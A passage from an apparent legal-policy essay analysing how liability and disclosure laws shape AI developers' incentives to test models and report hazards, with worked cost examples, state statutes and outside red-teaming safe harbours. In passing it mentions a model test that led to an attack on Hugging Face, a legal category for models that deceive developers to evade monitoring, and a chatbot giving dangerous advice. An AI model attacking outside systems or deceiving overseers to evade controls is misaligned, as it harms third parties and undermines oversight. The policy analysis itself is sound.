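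Wagner then looked at 43 little-studied chemicals. The number of patents mentioning a chemical was almost unrelated to the number of long-term animal studies on it, with a correlation of 0.09 (1 would be a perfect match). Companies were finding new uses for these chemicals without a matching effort to learn whether they were safe. The number of court cases about a chemical, however, closely tracked the number of studies of its effects on human populations, with a correlation of 0.94. Wagner takes this as compelling evidence that the law penalises research.

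Wagner's evidence that liability discourages testing is inconclusive. Lawsuits can lead to more research as well as result from it. In an example Wagner cites, lawsuits multiplied after a 1979 study linked the morning-sickness drug Bendectin to birth defects, and the publicity attracted more researchers. The number of cases also did not rise with the number of long-term animal studies, a result that Wagner calls puzzling and that does not fit the theory that damaging research invites litigation. She concedes that nobody can prove that tort rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about hazards, and that some may have tested in secret.

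A manufacturer might fear research because a test that raises a false alarm can cost it nearly as much as one that finds a real danger. The drug Bendectin, for example, was off the market by the time scientists agreed that it was at most a weak cause of birth defects.

In individual cases, companies have left known gaps in their testing unfilled. A. H. Robins made the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive and one of the best-known disasters in product liability. The company's director of scientific development wrote in a memo that it had too little animal data on the device's long-term safety. According to another memo, nobody had formally tested how well the device's string would last.

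Liability was only one reason for the ignorance. Customers assumed that products were safe, so testing didn't help sell them. Managers expected to move on before any harm appeared. A study of nine companies found that responsibility for design was so divided that officials could mistakenly believe someone else had done the safety tests.

Requiring tests before sale seems to produce more testing. Makers of drugs and pesticides generally had to submit tests before they could sell their products. The National Research Council found no toxicity data for 25% of drugs and drug ingredients and 38% of pesticides and their ingredients, compared with 76% to 82% of unregulated chemicals, though drugs also differ from industrial chemicals in other ways. A duty to report existing tests achieved much less. Makers of new chemicals had this duty, but only about 17% of their notices contained any information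 about long-term effects.

### Whether AI developers can stay ignorant

In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), Wagner argues that companies, especially in the biomedical field, have held off liability by controlling what scientists know about their products. AI developers have less control over what outsiders know about a released model. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot thousands of times a day, whereas a government study of whether a chemical caused cancer in animals took six to eight years. Wagner's argument also applies mainly to delayed harms that leave no trace of their cause, but a chatbot's transcript records what it told the user even if the developer never ran a test.

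So *r* may be fairly high for a popular chatbot, at least for proving what the model did. Ignorance protects a developer better when outsiders can't examine the model, as in an internal deployment, or when nobody can tell which model a criminal used.

Ramakrishnan points out that this second possibility can affect how a developer releases its model. Logs may show that a criminal used a model kept on the developer's own servers, but there may be no logs if the developer publishes the weights. Suppose, in the example, that victims can prove causation with probability 0.95 if the model stays on the developer's servers and 0.3 if the weights are published. A strictly liable developer that kept the model on its servers would test it, at an expected cost of $18 million. If it published the weights, it would skip the test and expect to pay $6 million. Strict liability would thus make it $12 million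 cheaper to publish the weights, even though that release is harder to trace and impossible to recall.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence counteracts this, because a jury can treat an unjustified open release as careless. The example only partly supports him. Even if a jury would certainly find the untested open release careless, the developer would expect to pay $6 million for it, compared with $8 million for testing the model and keeping it on its servers. Negligence therefore only reduces the advantage of the untested open release to $2 million.

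He also thinks strict liability would at best partly overcome the broader reluctance to test, because evidence that a company knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. His argument that lawsuits discourage frontier developers from testing is based on these incentives and on the history of toxic substances. He allows that developers aren't driven entirely by self-interest, but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

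### Testing as evidence in the Raine case

The Raine family's complaint and OpenAI's answer show how lawyers already use a developer's testing. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed its safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week, and that Sam Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time to attack the model in search of flaws. Several later suits against OpenAI repeat the allegation about rushed testing. One, brought by First County Bank, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

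In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI calls its mental health testing "state-of-the-art", says the model passed, and cites its published safety scorecard. It adds that it keeps testing its models after release and updates them in response.

The two sides disagree about the facts, but both treat testing as a sign of care. The family argues that OpenAI tested too little, and doesn't rely on a damaging test result. Arguments like this raise *b* and make not testing more expensive. This evidence suggests that Wagner's picture, in which a company is safest from liability if it never tests, doesn't fit consumer chatbots very well. The family has the transcripts, so it doesn't need OpenAI's tests to show what the chatbot said. The tests bear mainly on breach and punitive damages, and would do little to show whether the conversations caused Adam's death.

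The dispute does point to subtler ways of avoiding knowledge of risks. If a developer plans months of evaluation and then cuts it short, claimants can show the jury that it didn't follow its own plan. A developer that planned only a week of evaluation would look more consistent, even though it knew just as little.

A developer can also choose tests that its model is likely to pass. The example assumed that a test always finds the hazard. Suppose there is also a weak test that costs the same $2 million and never finds anything. If a jury would see through it with probability *d*, the developer expects to pay

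2 + 20*rd*

This is less than the $8 million cost of the real test and fix unless *r* times *d* is above 0.3. So a court that gives developers credit for testing has to tell a thorough test from a superficial one. OpenAI's scorecard could be good evidence of care, but only if its mental health tests resembled the long conversations the Raines describe.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's testing was adequate, and pleadings show how lawyers argue about tests after an injury, not how laboratories choose them beforehand. It would be stronger evidence if developers tested differently when they faced greater legal exposure, for instance if a company expanded its mental health testing after the first suits. But bad publicity could also explain that change.

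### When the test does the damage

The test in the example is harmless, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. If a liability rule covers internal tests, a developer has to consider the harm that testing could cause as well as the harm it prevents.

OpenAI should count this harm. The test in the example saves society only $2 million, so if running it carried a 1% chance of doing $300 million of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $3 million, nobody should run it in that form. The developer should isolate the model better or use a safer test. Negligence encourages this if a jury can identify the missing precaution, and strict liability encourages it whether or not a jury can.

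But strict liability can also stop tests that are worth running. If victims of the released model could prove causation with probability 0.95, the developer would gain only $1 million by testing, while society would gain $2 million. A test expected to cause $1.5 million of harm would still be worthwhile for society, but the developer would skip it if it had to pay for all of that harm. Strict liability for internal tests therefore works best when the developer is also very likely to pay for the harm its released models cause. If liability for releases were looser, developers would have a reason to release models without testing them.

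The incident is weak evidence about how legal exposure affects testing. OpenAI ran a dangerous test even though it could foresee trouble, but it probably faced little liability under existing tort law because the victim's losses were mostly financial.

### Making ignorance expensive

A legislature or court could directly penalise the failure to test. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) proposes that courts treat a manufacturer's failure to test its chemicals as a public nuisance in its own right. Plaintiffs would not have to show a physical injury, so the manufacturer could no longer benefit from the lack of evidence that its product had hurt anyone. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI is more conventional, because it concerns an attack that actually happened.

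In the example, a strictly liable developer facing an *r* of 0.5 expects to pay $10 million if it doesn't test and $18 million if it does. The expected penalty for not testing would have to exceed $8 million to make testing cheaper. Presuming causation against untested developers would also work, since it would raise *r* to 1, but it could make a developer pay for harm that another company's model had caused. Either approach requires a court to decide which tests the developer should have run.

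Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and is in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models properly. But regulation can also discourage testing. Wagner (2004) warns that existing laws often fail to make companies look for harm and then impose extra regulation on those that find it. Illinois's audit law partly avoids this problem because the developers it covers must undergo audits whether or not they have already found something wrong.

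## How each rule changes the incentive to disclose

A developer that finds a hazard in its model has to decide whether to record it, whether to keep the record, and whether to tell outsiders. Each choice affects what a claimant can later prove.

### From the test to the courtroom

Suppose an engineer finds, a month before release, that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in very long conversations. If she writes a report, a claimant can probably obtain it through discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. If she only tells her manager in person, a claimant's lawyer can still question them both under oath, but only if the lawyer knows whom to ask.

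The manager might tell her to send the finding to the company's lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects her request for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so the claimant can still ask what the test showed.

A company may routinely delete old files until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, when it must start preserving anything relevant. If it loses electronic files anyway, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that the files were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. A developer whose test logs expire after thirty days will usually avoid that presumption if nobody has complained by then. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would prevent this by making developers keep test results for six years. European judges will be able to order disclosure once a claim is plausible, but this won't help if the developer has already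 deleted the logs.

Disclosure to a regulator also creates evidence. Morgan Lewis' *Automotive Manufacturers Rising Litigation Risks Fuel Caution* (2025) warns carmakers that claimants' lawyers increasingly build class actions on recall documents, which they may cite as proof that the company knew of a defect before selling the cars. Alston & Bird (2015) reports a ruling that General Motors had not waived privilege by giving information to the federal car-safety regulator during a recall. Alston & Bird worried that other courts might disagree, which would make manufacturers less open with the regulator. Both law firms defend companies, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but their warnings are still examples of the advice that cautious companies receive.

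Fixing a flaw after an accident can look like an admission. Courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair to prove carelessness, because allowing it would discourage repairs. But California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability claims. Adam Raine's parents might therefore be able to cite safeguards that OpenAI added after his death as evidence that ChatGPT's design was defective, but not as evidence that OpenAI was careless.

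### What it is worth to hide a hazard

Take the model from the testing example, and suppose the developer has run the test and found the hazard. The model now has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $30 million fix would halve that risk. If the developer hides its records, victims have a 50% chance of proving that the model harmed them, and a jury would find the developer careless half the time. If it keeps the records, they prove causation and also show whether it fixed the hazard. The developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

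| What the developer does | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the hazard, keeps the records | 80 | 30 |
| Fixes the hazard, hides the records | 55 | 42.5 |
| Leaves the hazard, keeps the records | 100 | 100 |
| Leaves the hazard, hides the records | 50 | 25 |

Under negligence, a developer that fixes the hazard wants to keep its records because they prove it was careful. Under strict liability, it saves $25 million by hiding them, because careful developers also pay and the records help victims prove causation. This illustrates Ramakrishnan's main point about disclosure, that strict liability makes evidence of causation more expensive for the developer. His open-release example also fits, because a developer with no usage logs has nothing to delete and so can't break a rule on deletion.

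The comparison reverses for a developer that leaves the hazard in place. Hiding the records saves it $50 million under strict liability and $75 million under negligence, where the records would prove carelessness as well as causation. A defender of strict liability can therefore argue that it gives careless companies less incentive to hide their records.

But Ramakrishnan's reply about testing applies to disclosure too, because proof of culpability can still bring punitive damages under strict liability. If records of an unfixed hazard increased awards by 20%, hiding those records would save $70 million under strict liability and $95 million under negligence. So he is right that a careless developer would still have a strong reason to hide evidence under strict liability, though a weaker one than under negligence. Legislatures could abolish punitive damages, but he thinks the drawback would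 be too great, since compensatory damages alone can leave companies taking too little care.

With these figures, a developer's cheapest course under either rule is to leave the hazard and hide the records. Compared with fixing the hazard and keeping the records, this saves $30 million under strict liability but only $5 million under negligence, so a small change in the odds would be enough to change the developer's choice under negligence. If victims could prove causation 80% of the time without the records, a developer facing negligence would fix the hazard and keep the records. A strictly liable developer would also fix the hazard but would still hide the records.

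A penalty for missing records has a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would allow juries to infer fault or a defect from missing records. If they always did, then under a negligence-like test, leaving the hazard and hiding the records would cost the developer $50 million instead of $25 million. Fixing the hazard and keeping the records would be cheaper, at $30 million. The inference has less effect under the ARCH Act's kind of strict liability, where fault and defect don't matter, unless juries can also infer causation.

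Under safe harbours, the incentive to disclose differs more sharply between developers. A developer that has met the conditions wants records to prove it. But most of the proposals withdraw protection from a reckless developer, and a record of a known, unfixed hazard may be the best evidence of recklessness. If the developer would otherwise be immune, hiding that record saves it the full $100 million. The record is harder to hide if an outside auditor sees the test results.

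### What claimants find when they have to look

Lawsuits also bring out information that companies would never have volunteered. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies finding that companies fear reputational damage from litigation more than financial losses. Strict liability, like the malfunction doctrine, reduces how much information lawsuits bring out because it gives claimants less reason to investigate.

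The main evidence comes from car safety recalls. Reynolds (2017) studied how private lawsuits contribute to them in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), Reynolds found that recalls following litigation were on average four times larger than others, and that most involved more dangerous defects, in parts more likely to be critical to occupants' safety.

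These averages don't prove that the lawsuits caused the recalls. A dangerous defect in a popular car injures more people, so it would lead to more lawsuits and a larger recall even if the lawyers discovered nothing. The Center for Justice & Democracy also campaigns to protect the right to sue. Individual cases are better evidence. After Brooke Melton died in a 2010 crash, an engineer working for her family's lawyer found that General Motors had changed a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number. The family settled confidentially in 2013, and General Motors began recalling cars the following February.

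Car defect cases are often product liability cases, so even a supposedly strict rule can lead claimants to investigate. Reynolds, as reported by Ramakrishnan, explains that the risk-utility test encourages investigation because the claimant usually has to hire an engineer to examine the design. How much information a lawsuit uncovers therefore depends on what the claimant must prove. Under the ARCH Act, lawyers would look hard for evidence of which model caused a catastrophe, but would have less reason to ask how its developer had tested it.

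Discovery also doesn't guarantee that the public learns anything. The Center for Justice & Democracy notes that confidential settlements and protective orders can keep safety information hidden. It adds that caps on damages give lawyers less reason to pay for an investigation, which is an argument against safe harbours that would cap a developer's liability.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

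A legislature could require developers to disclose what they know. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) shows how this can backfire. In its model, a company can pay to learn how risky its product is. Customers can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or never tested, so they assume its product carries the average risk of all silent companies' products.

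Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be safe or risky for its users. The developer earns $100 million if customers know it is safe, $36 million if they know it is risky and $64 million if they know that nobody has tested it. (The figures are invented but fit the formula that Polinsky and Shavell derive for a simple demand curve.) If the law requires disclosure, a developer that tests earns $68 million on average, only $4 million more than one that doesn't test.

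If the law allows silence, customers suspect that a silent developer is hiding a bad result, and that developer earns $54 million when half of all developers test. A developer that tests earns $100 million half the time, when it can announce a good result. Otherwise it stays silent and earns $54 million. Its average is $77 million, so it would pay up to $23 million for the test. Under a duty to disclose, it would have to announce bad results too, and it would not run the test even for $10 million.

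Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose gives customers the bad news that companies already have, but companies that may stay silent learn more about their products' risks and announce the good news. The same holds under negligence, because a careful company pays no damages and its customers bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because customers expect full compensation and so don't care about the risk.

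That result changes if customers can take precautions and lose their compensation when they don't. A strictly liable company then has a reason to volunteer even bad news. For instance, the developer of a medical model would want radiologists to know which scans the model misreads.

The model fits frontier AI only partly, because it assumes that victims are customers and always receive the compensation the liability rule entitles them to. A bystander killed in the open-weight attack was not a customer, and the victim's family might need a published test result to prove its case. If disclosure helps claimants prove their case, strict liability no longer makes companies indifferent to it. A duty to disclose would then discourage testing for a second reason, because the results would give claimants evidence as well as warn customers.

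Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing. In practice, regulators know too little to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Regulators of frontier AI have much less experience than bicycle regulators.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have imposed disclosure duties on frontier developers. California's law came first (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with an audit law, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as closely modelled on the other two.

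| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for each new model | Much the same, with a framework that describes their methods "in detail" | Their safety practices and, from 2028, a summary of an annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief it occurred | 72 hours |
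| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Tech Jacks Solutions gives the Illinois deadlines from the bill as the legislature passed it. Illinois, California and New York all set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $500 million a year.

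These laws mostly require developers to report tests without specifying which tests to run. In California, a large developer must follow its own published framework and summarise the assessments it carries out under it. Because the developer can be penalised for breaking commitments in the framework, it has a reason to commit to less. Illinois goes furthest towards requiring the investigation itself. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors must examine a model's risks and the measures against them. Neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer publishes only a "high-level summary", but must give the full report to the attorney general or the state's emergency agency on request.

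California and New York also require large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the only one of these duties aimed specifically at tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

California and New York define a critical incident narrowly. Their definitions cover a catastrophe, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the theft of model weights or tampering with them if somebody is injured. Nobody was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the losses were far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The attack might still qualify under a fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That category requires signs of a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour that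 an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. A death like Adam Raine's would probably not count, because a chatbot giving harmful replies is not obviously a loss of control.

The two states' deadlines also give developers different incentives to investigate an alert. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't investigate an alert can argue that the period never began. New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if no one has drawn that conclusion.

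Neither statute gives victims a new right to sue over a violation, and New York's expressly denies one. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a claimant can't use one to get a copy from the state. But the exemption doesn't make the reports privileged in court. Both statutes preserve existing rights and remedies, and neither bars a claimant from obtaining the developer's own copy through discovery. A company drafting an incident report therefore has to expect that a claimant may read it.

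The penalties are too small to outweigh that worry. In the earlier example, a strictly liable developer saved $30 million by leaving the hazard in place and hiding the records. Even a guaranteed $3 million penalty would not change its choice, though publicity or reports from employees might. California protects staff who assess or manage critical risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. But the engineer who found that the chatbot gave dangerous advice might not qualify, because a danger is catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

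*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the basic design of SB 53. Under the law, developers choose their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to set detailed rules now, and that better evidence will help them later. But it finds that California needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity for evaluation. The narrow definition of an incident is an example of the first problem because, if near misses don't count, the state will miss much of the evidence the law is meant to produce.

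### A federal demand without a statute

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure, a shorter deadline than any state had set. The part of the task force's statement that Eastland quotes doesn't define an incident or name a penalty. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the government to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do.

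A company that obeys the demand takes the same risk as a carmaker that announces a recall. The regulatory relief the task force later proposed would not stop a victim from using the report in a private suit.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois law would let a developer choose to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's own duties, but only if that standard matches the state's requirements for risk assessment, independent audits and incident reports. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reports. A press statement from a task force would not qualify in any of the three states.

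### Privileged reports

Aviation and medicine deal with the fear of lawsuits by protecting certain reports. Pilots can confidentially report mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Congress bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from being used as evidence in damages suits, though claimants can use the facts the Board's investigators collect. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can report errors to a specialist safety organisation without having to give the report to a claimant, but the patient's medical records remain available.

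A similar privilege for AI would protect the developer's report to the state but leave its logs, transcripts and test data open to discovery. Victims could still build a case from that raw material, but they would lose the company's analysis of what went wrong, which may be the easiest evidence to explain to a jury. In exchange, regulators would probably hear about more near misses.

If safety reports are privileged, a developer may label everything a safety report. The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), which concerned a privilege for road-safety data. A county could withhold accident reports that it had gathered to apply for federal safety money, but the sheriff's copies, made for ordinary police work, remained available to claimants. An AI statute could similarly protect documents written for the regulator but not those that engineers would have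 written anyway.

Removing names may protect frontier developers less than it protects pilots. There are thousands of pilots, so NASA can remove names and publish what it learns. With only a handful of frontier developers, an anonymous account of an unusual incident may still identify the company. The privilege would also not help a developer that fears bad publicity more than lawsuits.

### Outside researchers and embedded evaluators

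Outsiders can also find hazards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers' terms of use discourage this, because researchers who try to make a model misbehave may lose their accounts or face legal threats. It proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find.

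Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea, but putting it into practice required the companies' consent. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from other sources, such as terms of use. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* went further, proposing standard reports for flaws and a centre to pass them to every developer affected.

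Under every liability rule, legal protection for outside researchers weakens a developer's incentive to hide hazards, because the developer gains little by deleting its record of a flaw that outsiders can find and publish. But outside researchers can't examine a model that its developer uses only internally, so they could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

Developers began giving some independent evaluators access to their premises and systems in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but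 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An embedded evaluator is a potential witness whom the developer doesn't employ, and a claimant could subpoena the evaluator's notes. This makes it riskier for the developer to hide a bad result, but it also gives the developer a reason to limit what the evaluator sees. These arrangements are voluntary, so the developer doesn't have to renew them. Letting developers redact confidential information is reasonable when a report would help attackers, but a developer might also call an embarrassing test result confidential. It would be safer to let a third party decide disputed redactions.

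### Extra damages for concealment

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures increase liability for developers that do not disclose incidents. A developer that had not disclosed an incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to discover it, would owe additional damages to the victim or the government if the victim successfully sued. It would also owe extra if it had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of harm. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for the same failure.

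He also suggests penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after neglecting a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented it. This would give developers a reason to publicise their own precautions, since doing so would put pressure on competitors.

The extra damages have to be large, because the developer pays them only if the victim wins. Suppose again that victims can prove causation with probability *r* when a strictly liable developer hides its records. A developer that has fixed the hazard gains nothing by hiding them if total damages are at least

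1 / *r*

times the harm. When *r* is one half, double damages are enough. When it is one tenth, the developer must owe ten times the harm, or $10 billion for a $1 billion accident. Many developers could not pay that, and the extra $9 billion would be at the edge of what the Supreme Court usually allows for punitive damages. The better a company hides the evidence, the less this remedy deters it. Fines that don't depend on a successful lawsuit avoid the problem, but they would have to be far higher than those in the three state laws.

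Personal liability would still matter to the directors of a company that is about to fail. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer which learns it has caused a ruinous harm may take even greater risks before judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive. Keeping the harm secret gives it more time to do so. If developers had to report within days, the authorities would at least know that the company had become more dangerous.
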